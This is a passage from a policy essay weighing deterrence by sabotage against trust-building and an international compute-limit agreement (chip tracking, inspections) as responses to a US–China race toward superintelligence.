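Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a leading state could not reassure its rivals. They defend deterrence by sabotage, a strategy Hendrycks had proposed with Schmidt and Wang. They write that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them, and that American assurances of peaceful intent would not comfort Russia.

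They are probably right about bare assurances. But Patell and Guest object that this kind of argument leaves out the possibility that states can build trust deliberately. Their model also suggests that China could prefer waiting to war without fully trusting the United States, as long as it thought American domination was unlikely enough.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, both would prefer to hold back together, and each races only because it fears the other will. If they are right, evidence that the other side is holding back could change what a government wants to do. But such evidence won't help if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that no assurance can be believed, and the two sides will race even though neither wants to.

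Hendrycks and Khoja do not rule out agreements, but they think governments will accept inspections only when they can also punish violations. They think the threat of sabotage could provide the pressure to comply and eventually give way to a system of verification. That threat requires data centres to stay vulnerable, and they advise against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, wants to protect data centres so that nobody is tempted to strike first. If American data centres were too well protected to sabotage, China would lose one of the few ways to enforce an American promise without relying on American goodwill.

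Limits on both countries would avoid some of this difficulty, because neither would have to trust the other with a decisive lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict how much compute anyone could use to train a model. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and interviews and whistleblower protections would help detect banned research. Members would use export controls against countries outside the coalition, so chip denial would continue, but China would help enforce it.

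The limits would have to tighten as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, as in the earlier example, then after one year a model trained at the limit would match one that had previously needed three times as much compute. The agreement would also require both governments to open their most valuable data centres to foreign inspectors, and Washington would have to give up its aim of having the largest possible lead.
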